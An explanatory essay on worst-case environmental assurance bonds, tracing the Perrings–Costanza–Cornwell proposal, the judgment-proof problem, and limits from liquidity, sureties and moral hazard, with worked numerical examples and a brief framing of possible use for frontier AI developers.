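# Environmental assurance bonds for uncertain worst-case harms, and their possible use for frontier AI

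## What an assurance bond is and what problem it addresses

An environmental assurance bond is money, or a guarantee of money, that a firm pledges before it starts an activity that could damage the environment. The firm gets the pledge back if it meets its obligations; otherwise, the money pays for the harm. American regulators already require such bonds for mines, landfills and oil wells. Between 1989 and 1994, the ecological economists Charles Perrings, Robert Costanza and Laura Cornwell developed a stricter kind, the worst-case bond, which equals the cost of the largest damage the activity could plausibly do. They meant it for activities so new that nobody can say how likely the damage is. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are possible candidates for such bonds because there is also no statistical record of the worst harm their models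 might do.

A hypothetical small firm has invented an industrial chemical and wants to sell it. Short laboratory tests show nothing alarming, but nobody knows what the chemical does over twenty years in groundwater or in a human body, because it did not exist twenty years ago. The firm has $20 million in assets, and the worst harm toxicologists can seriously propose (a ruined aquifer, and illness among the people who drink from it) would cost $200 million.

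### Why a lawsuit afterwards may not be enough

The usual legal answer to a case like this is liability, under which the firm sells its chemical and people who are harmed can sue. Liability is attractive when knowledge is scarce, because no official has to guess the damage in advance. Bohm and Russell (1985), in a handbook chapter on the instruments of environmental policy, thought it could suit cases where experts can say only that the loss lies somewhere between nothing and a catastrophe. They added that a bond or an insurance policy might back the firm's liability.

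Environmental harm often comes to light years or decades after the act that caused it, and by then the firm may no longer exist. Boyd (2001), in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, reviewed the American rules on financial assurance, which is any proof that a firm can pay for its future environmental obligations. He describes how a company can sell its assets piece by piece, or let them run down, and dissolve before anyone has a claim against it. Bankruptcy has much the same effect, since a bankrupt firm's victims can recover only part of what it owes them, if anything.

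Even if the firm still exists when people near its factory fall ill, they have to prove that its chemical caused their disease, rather than smoking, another factory, or bad luck. Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, point out that it is usually impossible to determine with any certainty whether a local chemical company contributed to deaths near its waste dump. Science can offer a statistical relationship, but a court may require more. Bohm and Russell observed that the law requires proof of guilt even where innocence would have been easy to prove if anyone had had a reason to do so.

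The firm may also not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers who are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay the damages a court would award. Its example is someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. Losing the case costs him $30,000, the same as if he had caused only $30,000 of harm, so the other $70,000 does not affect how careful he is beforehand.

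In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A firm that cares only about its average outcome, and whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. Suppose a $1 million treatment plant would cut the chance of the chemical firm's $200 million disaster by one percentage point. The plant would save society $2 million on average, but it would save the firm only one per cent of its $20 million in assets, or $200,000, so the firm does not build it. Shavell proved that under strict liability, where an injurer pays whether or not it was careless, an injurer with few enough assets takes no care at all. It may also go ahead with an activity that it would have dropped if it had to pay for the whole loss.

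The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm can avoid all liability by taking proper care. But a court has to determine what proper care was, which is hard for a chemical that nobody understood at the time.

The firm may also choose not to insure itself. The premium for full cover would reflect $200 million of losses, $180 million of which would otherwise fall on other people, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay to protect them. Shavell found that a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys none until its assets pass a certain threshold.

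Firms with obligations larger than their net worth are not rare, at least in some industries. Boyd cites a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study that estimated this was true of 37 out of 40 medium-sized waste-disposal firms. He also cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who compared the number of small companies in 1967 and 1980 and attributed a 20 per cent rise to the wish to avoid liability. A comparison of two years is thin evidence of a motive, but the EPA finding doesn't depend on inferring one.

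Victims may go uncompensated because nobody can hold the firm responsible or because the firm cannot pay. Legal economists long used the same terms for both problems, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose to distinguish them. The distinction matters for the design of a bond. Money that the firm sets aside in advance solves the problem of inability to pay, but it does not help victims who cannot prove causation unless the rules also require the firm to prove that it did not cause the harm before it gets the money back.

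### Risk and uncertainty

Insurers or regulators could handle much of this if the probability of harm were known. Costanza and Cornwell use "risk" for an event with a known probability and "uncertainty" for an event with an unknown one. Their example of risk is driving, where there have been enough accidents for insurers to calculate how often they happen and set profitable premiums. Their example of uncertainty is a person living near the disposal site of a newly synthesised toxic chemical, who may get cancer from it with a probability no one knows. They place risk and uncertainty on a continuum that starts at certainty, and they think most important environmental problems lie towards the uncertain end.

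Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, explains that estimating a probability requires a record of similar actions, and some actions have no precedent. Almost every new activity has some familiar parts. The chemical firm's reactors, drums and lorries have long histories, so a burst drum is an ordinary risk, but there is no record of what the new molecule does in the body over two decades. Perrings worries about "Thalidomide-type" surprises, after the sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960.

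A regulator can calculate the expected damage from an activity only if the odds of harm are known. The expected damage is the probability times the loss, and a charge of that size makes the firm pay for the risk it creates. If a chemical had a one per cent chance of doing $200 million of harm, the charge would be $2 million. Without known odds, experts may still roughly agree on how bad the worst plausible case would be, and a worst-case bond needs only that estimate. But Perrings accepts that for truly new actions the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete, so the worst outcome on the list may not be the worst that can happen.

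### Who pays, when, and who gets the money back

People use the word "bond" loosely for more than one way of putting money behind a promise. These arrangements differ in who pays, when they pay, and who gets the money back.

| Instrument | Who pays | When | Who gets the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit in escrow (an account that an independent party holds until agreed conditions come true) | The firm, in full | Before it starts | The firm, with interest, less whatever the harm has cost |
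| Surety bond | The firm pays a fee to a surety, a company that guarantees the bond; the surety pays for harm if the firm fails to | Fee while the bond stands; payment for harm after a default | The firm never recovers the fee; the surety may recover from the firm what it paid out |
| Trust fund | The firm, usually in instalments | Over a period of years | The firm, once it has met its obligations |
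| Insurance | The firm pays premiums; the insurer pays valid claims | Premiums each period; claims after harm | Nobody |
| Tax | The firm | As it sells or pollutes | Nobody; the government keeps it |

Cash is the safest of these for the public. The regulator can draw on it, meaning use it to repair harm or compensate victims, without first finding the firm or winning a lawsuit. The firm bears a carrying cost, which is the yearly cost of keeping the bond posted. For a cash deposit, that is the difference between the interest on the account and what the firm could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Costanza and Cornwell expected this difference to be minimal on average, but that doesn't help a firm that has $20 million and must deposit $200 million.

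That firm would have to look for a surety. Costanza and Cornwell give the usual fee as one to five per cent of the bond, which here is $2 million to $10 million, or up to half of the firm's assets. The actual fee may be higher. According to Boyd, a surety typically pays only when its client is insolvent or has walked away, so it prices a bond mainly by the client's chance of going bankrupt. An insurer also pays for solvent clients, so it looks much harder at how dangerous the activity is. But when a bond is ten times the size of the firm, the surety's right to reclaim its money from the firm is worth very little. The surety then bears the risk much as an insurer would, and would presumably charge an insurer's premium or decline the business.

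Some of the other instruments also work poorly when harm appears late. A trust fund that fills up over fifteen years may still be half empty when the claim arrives. Boyd explains that many insurance policies are "claims-made", meaning they cover only claims reported while the policy is running. If the chemical firm held such a policy for its ten years in business and the first illnesses appeared in year twenty, the policy would pay nothing. An "occurrence" policy would pay because it covers harm whose cause fell within the policy period, which is why insurers prefer not to sell it.

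### From bottle deposits to the materials-use fee

The refundable part of the idea comes from deposits on drinks containers. A deposit-refund system, as Bohm and Russell define it, charges a possible polluter the amount of the potential damage and refunds the same amount, in present value, on proof that the damage has not happened. Drinks companies ran such schemes themselves when empty bottles were worth refilling, and governments later required them to reduce litter. Resources' *Throwaway Containers and Solid Waste*, an article from the mid-1970s, dates Oregon's deposit law to 1972 and Vermont's to 1973. These schemes work without anyone having to catch litterers, because they have already paid the deposit and anyone who picks up the bottle can collect the refund. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) lists car batteries, motor oil and tyres among the other products that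 carry deposits, and notes that the method may control pollution about as efficiently as a tax on pollution.

The guarantee comes from the construction industry. The Miller Act, a US federal statute of 1935, requires contractors on federal construction projects to secure performance bonds, which guarantee that the contractor will do the work as agreed. Most contractors buy this guarantee from a surety. As Costanza and Cornwell described the Act in 1992, a contractor could avoid the surety's fee by depositing US government bonds or notes, which the government could collect on if the contractor defaulted and would otherwise return at the end of the job.

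In the early 1970s two economists, Robert Solow (1971) and Edwin Mills (1972), separately proposed a "materials-use fee" based on a worst-case assumption. Perrings, who traces the environmental bond to them, describes the fee as a charge on a material equal to its social cost if somebody eventually disposed of it "in the most harmful way possible". Suppose a tonne of solvent does $50 of harm when burned properly and $900 when poured into a river. The buyer would pay $900 at purchase and could get $850 back only by proving that the solvent was incinerated. The fee reverses the usual burden of proof, so a regulator does not have to monitor how each buyer disposes of the solvent.

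Solow and Mills had in mind materials whose effects people already understood, so the most harmful way to dispose of them was known. In 1985, Bohm and Russell, citing Solow, extended the idea to charging for the worst harm that an unfamiliar substance might cause. They suggested that for new chemicals and production processes, a court could estimate the likely maximum damage, and the producer would deposit that amount and recover it if certain conditions held. The firm could then start selling without waiting for a government test, and it would have a reason to look for dangers from the first day of its research. Perrings, and then Costanza and Perrings in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, developed this suggestion into a full scheme.

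### A known task and a harm that may never come

Regulators mostly use bonds to secure more predictable work, such as refilling a mining pit and replanting the ground. An engineer can estimate the cost of that work, and the regulator returns the bond once an inspector confirms that the company has done it. Boyd uses a landfill to illustrate the difference between bonds and insurance, while warning against drawing too sharp a line between them. The operator will certainly have to cap, replant and monitor the landfill, and operators tend to secure those tasks with bonds. The landfill may also poison the groundwater or make the neighbours ill, and operators tend to carry insurance for those harms.

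A worst-case bond covers a kind of risk that is ordinarily insured. The chemical firm's $200 million is a judgment about harm that might happen, so no contractor can quote for it. If the chemical proves harmless, the bond has nothing to pay for and the firm eventually gets the whole sum back, but deciding when to return it is difficult. Costanza and Cornwell would release portions of the bond as the firm demonstrates that the worst-case damage has not occurred or will be smaller than first estimated. Bohm and Russell say that in any deposit-refund system, the payer must be able to prove the absence of pollution at a tolerable cost. A shopper can meet the equivalent condition by returning an empty bottle, but the chemical firm would have to show that its product has not already caused a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

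## How the original proposal works

Perrings worked out the economics of the worst-case bond in 1989, Costanza and Perrings built a regulatory system around it in 1990, and Costanza and Cornwell presented that system to a wider audience in 1992. The main steps are the same in all three papers, but they differ on who keeps the interest on the deposit, which affects how much reason a company has to investigate its own product.

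### From deposit to refund

Suppose a chemical company wants to make a new solvent, and its factory will release smoke whose harm is roughly known. Under the 1990 scheme, the company pays a nonrefundable charge for this known damage. It also posts a bond to cover damage that the solvent might do but that nobody can predict with confidence.

Before production starts, the regulator estimates the largest damage the solvent could plausibly do. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) propose in *An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* that the regulator base this estimate on the best information it has and on advice from independent scientists. The company then deposits the full amount in an interest-bearing escrow account for a period set by the bond's terms.

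The regulator regularly reviews its estimate as scientists learn more about the solvent, and releases part of the bond if the company can show that the estimate was too high. If the solvent causes harm, the regulator uses money from the account to repair it. Costanza and Perrings would also compensate injured people from the account, while Costanza and Cornwell say only that this would "possibly" happen. The company gets back whatever remains at the end.

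Companies and regulators are bound to disagree about refunds, so Costanza and Cornwell wanted a quasi-judicial body, which settles disputes much as a court does, to decide how much to return and when. The company would bear the burden of proof. An existing regulator such as the EPA could run the accounts, but Costanza and Cornwell saw a case for a new, completely independent agency.

In the 1989 paper, the regulator keeps all the interest on the bond and spends it on public research. In the 1990 scheme, the company gets back its bond and a portion of the interest. The terms in the 1992 article are more generous to the company, which gets back each part of the bond with interest.

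### The worst believable loss

The largest possible damage is hard to estimate, partly because someone can always imagine something worse. The solvent might ruin an aquifer, but no one has proved that it couldn't also kill the plankton in every ocean. If the bond had to cover every imaginable harm, no company could post one.

Perrings dealt with this by borrowing from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who studied decisions that have no precedent. Shackle asked how surprised a decision-maker would expect to be if a given outcome happened, and scored this "potential surprise" from zero to one. Unlike potential surprise scores, probabilities have to add up to one, so assigning them requires a complete list of the possible outcomes. In *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research in Activities*, a companion to the 1989 paper, Perrings argues that nobody has such a list for an activity without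 precedent. A regulator can still say how surprising each outcome on an incomplete list would be.

Suppose the regulator's list for the solvent has three entries. The solvent might irritate workers' skin, at a cost of $5 million, which would surprise nobody. It might ruin an aquifer and sicken the people who drink from it, at a cost of $1 billion, which would not be very surprising to toxicologists who have seen what related chemicals do. Or it might kill the world's plankton, at a cost of trillions, which would astonish them all. The focus loss, a term Perrings took from Shackle's theory, is the most damaging outcome that would cause decision-makers little surprise, which here is the $1 billion harm from the ruined aquifer. Skin irritation is too minor to hold the regulator's attention, and the death of the plankton is too hard to believe.

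Perrings used the example of a decision to build nuclear power plants. If a meltdown would cause a cautious decision-maker minimal surprise, it is the focus loss, whatever its supposed probability. In an ordinary risk calculation, a regulator who believed that a $100 billion meltdown had a one-in-a-million chance would put the expected damage at $100,000. If the same regulator would not be much surprised by a meltdown, the focus loss is the full $100 billion.

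Using surprise this way keeps the wildest scenarios out of the bond, but it makes the bond's size depend on what the regulator finds surprising. Perrings thought the 1986 Chernobyl disaster might have had no effect on the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, even though it greatly changed how believable people found one. A bond based on focus loss could therefore jump after an accident elsewhere, even if engineers had learned nothing from it. Two regulators with the same evidence could also ask for different amounts because one was harder to surprise. Perrings offered no numerical cut-off to settle such differences.

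Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recommends Shackle's theory for risk analysis because an analyst can use only the knowledge available at the time, and what people learn later may surprise them.

In the companion paper, Perrings doesn't use the test of surprise and starts from the worst outcome that decision-makers can conjecture. He calls this "no more than a place to start", since research could lower the estimate. But without the test, the company might have to disprove every catastrophe, including the death of the plankton, that anyone on the regulator's staff could think of.

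### Perrings's formula

Perrings treats the familiar and the unfamiliar parts of a new activity differently. His formula for the bond is

*W = f(EZ + CZ)*

where *W* is the size of the bond. *EZ* is the expected loss from the familiar parts of the activity, for which past experience supplies the probabilities. *CZ* is the focus loss from the parts without precedent. The function *f* means only that the bond is zero when the sum is zero and rises as the sum rises; in the simplest case, the bond equals the sum. Perrings also attaches two dates to each term, one for when the harm would happen and one for when the regulator makes the estimate. With yearly reviews, a bond against harm in ten years' time could change up to ten times before the company got it back.

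The appendix to the 1989 paper measures these losses by how much the activity would reduce other people's output. For example, the solvent factory might stand upstream of a fishery, and its waste would reach the fish in ten years. Some of the waste is ordinary nutrients, which, based on past experience, have a 10 per cent chance of reducing the catch by 1,000 tonnes. The expected loss is 100 tonnes, or $500,000 at $5,000 a tonne. There is no past experience with the solvent, so the calculation uses the worst believable outcome, which is the loss of the whole 20,000-tonne catch, worth $100 million. The total loss is $100.5 million, nearly all of it from the solvent.

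This happens because Perrings multiplies the nutrient loss by its probability but counts the solvent loss in full, as if it were certain. He also adds something to the expected loss for the burden of living with risk, but this would make little difference in this example. He accepts that the result is a very cautious approach to new activities, at least at first.

The bond formula also excludes possible gains. Shackle's theory has a "focus gain" to match the focus loss, and Perrings defines it in his appendix, but he omits it from the formula because he assumes that society dislikes uncertainty. In the companion paper, he concedes that a society that enjoyed risk could reasonably look at the largest conjectured gain instead, but he advises against this because risk-loving societies have suffered enormous losses.

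Perrings is inconsistent about whether to discount future harm, which means counting it for less because it is further away. The main text of his 1989 paper describes the measure as undiscounted, but the formulas in the appendix discount it. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the $100.5 million loss to the fishery in ten years' time is equivalent to about $62 million today. A deposit of $62 million would cover the loss if it earned 5 per cent a year and the interest stayed in the account. But if the regulator spent the interest on research or paid it to the company, the account would still hold only $62 million when the fish died.

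### What a study is worth to the company

Perrings wanted the bond to do more than pay for accidents. He listed six functions, which overlap:

1. The bond shows how much importance the regulator attaches to letting the activity go ahead without further research.
2. It gives the company a reason to research the future effects of its own activity.
3. The interest on it pays for public research, and there is more of this money when the regulator is more worried.
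4. It affects when the company launches the activity.
5. It encourages enough research before the launch to rule out, as far as possible, catastrophes that would surprise nobody.
6. It insures the public against the believable losses that research cannot rule out.

Most of these functions depend on the carrying cost. In the companion paper, Perrings calculates the annual cost as *W(r − d)*, where *r* is the return the company could earn in the market and *d* is the interest rate the regulator pays on the deposit.

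Suppose the solvent company posts a $1 billion bond. The company could earn 8 per cent on that money in the market, but the regulator pays it 3 per cent, so the bond costs it $50 million a year. The company then spends $40 million on a study, which finds that the solvent breaks down before it can reach most of the aquifer. The regulator lowers its estimate of the worst damage to $400 million and reduces the bond to match. The bond now costs the company $20 million a year instead of $50 million, so the company recovers the cost of the study in sixteen months.

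The saving depends on how long the bond has left. With ten years left, the study saves $300 million in total, but with one year left it saves less than it costs. The company also has to decide whether to pay for the study before it knows the result. If the study had only a one-in-four chance of lowering the estimate to $400 million, and would otherwise change nothing, the average saving would be $7.5 million a year, and the company would need more than five years to recover the study's cost. Under Perrings's general rule, a profit-maximizing company will keep spending on research until the last dollar reduces the expected cost of the bond by one dollar.

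A company can also reduce its bond by making the activity safer. Costanza and Cornwell expected companies to fund independent research or switch to less damaging processes. If a sealed plant costing $40 million would keep most of the solvent out of the ground, building it would save the company as much as paying for a successful study. The people who drink from the aquifer would rather have the plant, because a study only changes what people know about the danger.

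Perrings adds that research can allow a company to produce more. The required bond rises with output because producing more increases the potential harm, so a company that shows its product to be safer can expand with a smaller bond than it would otherwise need.

One difficulty is that the company pays for the research and hopes for a particular result. Perrings recognized that a study should be able to raise the bond as well as lower it, but he expected privately funded research to understate the dangers. Public research would provide some check. Under the 1989 rules, the regulator would receive all the interest, so a $1 billion bond at 8 per cent would provide $80 million a year for independent studies. But a regulator that relies on this income has a reason to keep the bond high. Perrings mentioned a possible problem "on both sides", then assumed in his model that companies cannot foresee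 how public research will affect the bond.

The incentive to do research also depends on a substantial carrying cost, which conflicts with Costanza and Cornwell's claim that this cost would on average be minimal. If the gap between the market return and the interest on the deposit were half a percentage point, a $1 billion bond would cost $5 million a year. The same $40 million study would save $3 million a year, and the company would need more than thirteen years to recover its money. The company would still have reason to avoid causing harm, since it would lose part of its deposit, but much less reason to find out early whether its product was dangerous. Under the 1989 rules, where the company earns no interest, the study would save $48 million a year and pay for itself in ten months.

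An expensive bond also causes problems, especially for companies that cannot raise the deposit. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy complained in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* that economists had worked out the benefits of bonds without systematically exploring their limits.

### When the company launches

The company may also decide to do its research before it starts production. Perrings compares the company to a job-seeker who keeps searching until an employer offers at least the lowest wage they would accept. The company keeps researching until the regulator's figure for the bond falls to the largest amount it would accept.

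Suppose the solvent would earn $30 million a year after the cost of materials and a normal return on invested capital. If carrying a bond costs 5 per cent of its value a year, the largest bond the company could accept is $600 million, which would cost it the full $30 million. If the regulator asks for $1 billion, the company would lose $20 million a year by launching the solvent, so it waits. If research then lowers the bond to $400 million, the carrying cost falls to $20 million, and the company can launch the solvent and make $10 million a year. If research never lowers the bond enough, the company gives up.

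The regulator can therefore delay an activity without banning it. This avoids an all-or-nothing decision when nobody knows much, and it gives the company something useful to do while it waits. But the delay depends on the activity's profits as well as its danger. A solvent that earned $200 million a year could go on sale at once with a $1 billion bond, and the company would still make $150 million a year. A much less profitable product with the same worst case might never reach the market. A regulator who wants certain research done before an activity starts would have to require that research directly.

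### One bond from start to finish

In this version of the solvent example, the company can afford to launch at once. The bond lasts twelve years, the study takes the first two, and the regulator pays the company the 3 per cent interest each year.

| Time | What happens | Deposit afterwards | Carrying cost per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The company deposits $1 billion and begins the $40 million study | $1 billion | $50 million |
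| End of year 2 | The regulator accepts the study and releases $600 million | $400 million | $20 million |
| End of year 12 | The regulator draws $50 million to clean up contaminated wells and releases $350 million | Nothing | Nothing |

The company spends $390 million in total: $300 million on carrying costs over the twelve years, $40 million on the study and $50 million on the wells. Without the study it would have spent $650 million. The regulator's first estimate was twenty times the actual damage, yet the company gets back $950 million of its $1 billion deposit. Under a tax based on the same estimate, it would have lost the whole billion. The main attraction of a refundable payment when nobody knows the size of the harm is that the regulator can start from a very high figure without charging the company for damage it does not do.

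The public depends on the regulator having been right to release $600 million after two years. If the wells had cost $700 million to clean up, the account would have held only $400 million. In principle the regulator could raise the bond again, because Perrings lets it rise or fall with new evidence. But by then the company might have spent the released money, and bad news about its main product would make it harder to borrow more.

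The example also assumes that a two-year study can reveal most of what matters. Perrings thinks that if the harm would appear long after the project ends, there may be nothing more to learn in the meantime, and a bond of fixed value may be reasonable. A $1 billion bond held for twenty years would cost the company $1 billion in lost returns, at $50 million a year, even if the solvent proves harmless and the company gets its whole deposit back.

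The account may also hold too little to cover harm that nobody foresaw. Perrings claimed only that companies would have a reason to look as far ahead as they could.

### The precautionary polluter pays principle

Costanza and Cornwell presented the bond as a way to combine two principles that environmental policymakers already accepted. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should act against possible harm before they are certain of it. Perrings, in *Reserved Rationality and the Precautionary Principle*, describes this as committing resources today. Costanza and Cornwell objected that the principle does not specify how many resources to commit or which possible harms matter most. The polluter pays principle makes polluters responsible for the cost of the damage they do, but regulators struggle to apply it when they do not know the size or timing of the damage.

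Costanza and Cornwell named the combination the "precautionary polluter pays principle", or 4P, because polluters would pay in advance and for uncertain damage too. A company that does no harm pays only the bond's carrying cost, so the scheme is less harsh than its name suggests.

They wanted the money in advance for a psychological reason. They cited research on "social traps", situations where immediate rewards draw people into behaviour that harms them later, and said that when people learn about costs matters more than how large those costs are expected to be. A manager may give little thought to a lawsuit that could come in twenty years but will notice having to deposit $50 million this year.

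Costanza and Cornwell also wanted scientists to pay more attention to the "worst edge" of the range of possibilities. Their example was global warming. Svante Arrhenius described the greenhouse effect and humanity's possible influence on it in 1896, but the idea remained a curiosity until the 1980s. They believed that scientists looking for worst cases could easily have anticipated the problem. This is probably too confident, because the right warning from 1896 is much easier to pick out after a century of evidence. Still, a company with a large bond would have a financial reason to check such a warning, and nobody had a comparable reason to check Arrhenius's.

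The original proposal describes three uses for the bond. In one, property developers would post a bond large enough to cover the worst environmental and economic effects of a project, and they would get money back for effects that did not occur. Some local governments already charged developers impact fees, but these were flat, so a developer who built carefully paid the same as one who did not. Property development looks like the most practical of the three uses because one developer is responsible for one site and inspectors can visit it.

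For toxic chemicals, the bond would reflect the worst damage that releases of the chemical could do, and each user would get a refund for causing less damage than that. Costanza and Cornwell had in mind factories, farmers, and homeowners who spray their lawns, and they expected the system to be self-policing. It is hard to see how that could work for farmers, because when rain washes pesticide from fifty farms into one river, no farmer can easily show how little of it came from his own fields. The regulator therefore has no good way to decide who deserves a refund.

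They also suggested a bond on carbon dioxide emissions, based on the worst estimates of future damage from climate change. They preferred this to a carbon tax, which they thought would have to rest on even more uncertain estimates of how much carbon dioxide the world can safely emit. The bond's advantage is that emitters would get money back if warming turned out to be mild. But the damage depends on everyone's emissions over many decades, so one power company cannot prove that its own share did no harm. Its own behaviour would hardly affect its refund, which would depend mostly on how the climate responded and what other countries did.

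Costanza and Cornwell saw the bond as a complement to existing regulation and other incentives, best suited to cases where uncertainty is high. They warned that several well-intentioned bonding systems had failed because of simple oversights in how governments set them up. They left the administrative details to future talks among companies, environmental groups, regulators and scientists, and said that Costanza's institute was planning these talks with the EPA to prepare for pilot studies.

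## Economic theory on liquidity, precaution and refunds

An employer who cannot watch a worker all day has much the same problem as a regulator who cannot watch a factory. A jeweller, for example, could ask a new assistant who will often be alone with the stock to deposit $50,000, which he would keep if she stole and otherwise return when she left. Labour economists had already studied the weaknesses of such deposits at length when Costanza and Perrings published their bonding scheme in 1990. Shogren and colleagues applied those lessons to environmental bonds in a 1991 working paper, and Herriges, Shogren and Govindasamy published a journal version, *The Limits to Environmental Bonds*, in 1993. They identified three limits: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions on contracts.

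### Three limits from labour economics

Moral hazard is the temptation to behave badly when somebody else bears the loss. The deposit deals with the assistant's temptation to steal, but it tempts the jeweller to accuse her falsely and keep the $50,000. A regulator who holds a company's bond is in the same position as the jeweller. In *Three Essays in Natural Resource and Environmental Economics*, a dissertation that includes a study of bonds for tropical logging, Kuusela (2013) points out that moral hazard affects both sides. If a government might confiscate the bond of a company that followed the rules, the company may decide that it will lose the money anyway and stop paying for precautions.

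A liquidity constraint is a shortage of ready money. An honest assistant may not have $50,000, and a bank has little reason to lend it to her. The deposit then keeps out honest people without savings as well as thieves. Kuusela notes that the constraint gets tighter as the possible environmental damage grows.

Contract law also limits forfeitures. Courts in common-law countries, for instance, generally refuse to enforce a term that makes one party forfeit far more than the other lost. This matters when most wrongdoing goes unnoticed. If each leak does $1 million of harm and a regulator can trace only one in ten, a company that pays $1 million per traced leak expects to pay only $100,000 for each leak it causes. To deter leaks properly, the regulator would have to take $10 million per traced leak. Under Costanza and Cornwell's scheme, the regulator draws only what the harm costs, which would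 probably satisfy a court but give the company too little reason to prevent leaks. A legislature could authorise larger forfeitures, so this is probably the easiest of the three limits to relax.

Dickens, Katz and Lang (2021) observe that monitoring workers is costly, while demanding a larger bond costs the employer nothing. If none of these limits existed, the jeweller would therefore remove his security cameras and ask for a deposit of $5 million. Real employers spend a lot on supervision, which suggests that something keeps deposits small.

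Shogren and colleagues used the example of "nonpoint" farm pollution, which reaches water from many fields instead of one pipe. Since the regulator cannot tell whose chemicals are in the river, a farmer may lose his deposit because of his neighbours or the rain, which gives him less reason to be careful. Liquidity is also a problem, since much of a farmer's wealth is in land and machinery and he may have to borrow the deposit. If the regulator keeps the deposit, the farmer can argue in court that nobody has proved that his fields caused the pollution.

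### What the bond does for precaution

Liquidity is a particular problem for a worst-case bond, because the bond may be several times what the company owns. Suppose a company has $200 million in assets, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it causes $1 billion of harm. A safety programme costing $5 million a year would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. The programme would prevent an average of $9 million of harm a year (0.9 per cent of $1 billion), which is $4 million more than it costs.

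Without a bond, the company can lose at most its $200 million, so the programme saves it only 0.9 per cent of that, or $1.8 million a year. The company therefore has no financial reason to spend the $5 million. This is the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described in 1986. If the company had to deposit $1 billion of its own money, the programme would save it the full $9 million a year and be a good investment.

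However, the company doesn't have $1 billion. If it finds a surety to guarantee the bond, the public is covered, but the company can still lose only what it owns, and the surety would bear the other $800 million. The company will be more careful only if the surety can see the safety programme and lowers its fee accordingly.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reached a similar conclusion about insurance. Compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, because careful people then pay lower premiums, but it generally makes people less careful if insurers can't observe this. One reason is that the insurer pays for the harm. Another is that the premium leaves the customer with less to lose. For example, someone with $100,000 who pays a $10,000 premium has only $90,000 at stake. A surety bond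 avoids most of the first problem, because the surety can reclaim its money from the company, but it doesn't avoid the second.

| How the company meets the requirement | What a disaster costs the company | What the safety programme saves the company each year |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $200 million | $1.8 million |
| $1 billion of its own cash, if it had that much | $1 billion | $9 million |
| A surety that charges a flat $10 million a year | $190 million | $1.7 million |
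| A surety whose fee matches the risk it bears | About $200 million | About $9 million, including $7.2 million in lower fees |

A bond that the company gets from a surety can therefore compensate victims without making a disaster any less likely. It can prevent disasters only if the surety understands the activity well enough to tell a good safety programme from a bad one, and such sureties are hard to find when the activity is new.

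### What it costs to tie up a billion dollars

At the interest rates in the solvent example (8 per cent in the market and 3 per cent on the deposit), a $1 billion bond costs the company $50 million a year, ten times the cost of the safety programme. This cost isn't necessarily a loss to society because, as Costanza and Cornwell point out, other people can still use the money while it is on deposit. If the account holds government bonds, for example, the government can use the money and needs to borrow less from everyone else.

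Suppose the manager of the account lends the $1 billion to other businesses, which earn 7 per cent on it at the same risk. The economy loses the difference between 8 and 7 per cent, a real loss of $10 million a year in output. The account earns $70 million, of which $30 million goes to the company and $40 million to the regulator. That $40 million is a transfer from the company to the public.

The split depends on why the company's return was higher. If the company would have earned 8 per cent only by taking more risk, part of the gap is payment for that risk, and shareholders who lose the payment no longer bear the risk. The real loss is larger if the company had an unusually good project that nobody else would finance. The time that lawyers and underwriters spend arranging the bond is also a real loss, while a surety's profit is a transfer.

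The safety programme is worth $4 million a year after its own cost. If it were the bond's only benefit, the bond would be worthwhile only if its real cost were below $4 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the deposit. In this example the real cost is $10 million. The bond also pays victims and discourages activities that do more harm than good, and its carrying cost gives the company a reason to do research. But if a regulator already knows that the programme works, requiring it directly would be much cheaper.

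A transfer can also cause a real loss if it makes the company close. Suppose the activity earns $30 million a year before the costs of safety and accidents. The programme costs $5 million and the remaining risk costs $1 million on average, so the activity is worth $24 million a year to society, or $14 million after the real cost of the bond. But the company would have to pay $50 million a year in carrying costs, so it closes and society loses the $14 million a year.

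### Can a company raise that much?

Costanza and Cornwell anticipated much of the liquidity objection. One of their replies was that the carrying cost would be minimal on average. This is plausible for a large company that already owns $1 billion of government bonds, because it could move them into the account and keep collecting the interest. But the company in the example has to borrow $800 million. If lenders charge 9 per cent and the account pays 3 per cent, the loan costs a net $48 million a year, and depositing its own $200 million costs another $10 million.

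Kuusela's model also assumes that the cost of posting a bond rises at an increasing rate with the bond's size. He adds that lenders may charge more, or refuse to lend, if they doubt that the government will judge the company fairly at the end. Lenders get their money back only if the regulator releases the bond.

Costanza and Cornwell also argued that the bond would act as "forced savings", which could help countries such as the United States that save too little. The bond adds to saving only if companies pay the deposit out of money they would otherwise have spent. If a company borrows the deposit, the new debt offsets the saving.

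They also relied on the surety's usual fee of 1 to 5 per cent, which is $10 million to $50 million on a $1 billion bond. A bond that must stay in place for decades could cost that much every year. The range comes from the performance bonds that construction contractors buy. A surety for a bridge can look at the contractor's earlier bridges, and if the contractor fails, it can usually hire another to finish the job. In the example, the surety could not recover $800 million after a disaster. If the chance of disaster is known to be 1 per cent a year, its average loss is $8 million a year, and a 1 per cent fee would just about cover its risk and its costs. At 5 per cent, the average loss is $40 million a year. Worst-case bonds are meant for activities where nobody knows which figure is right.

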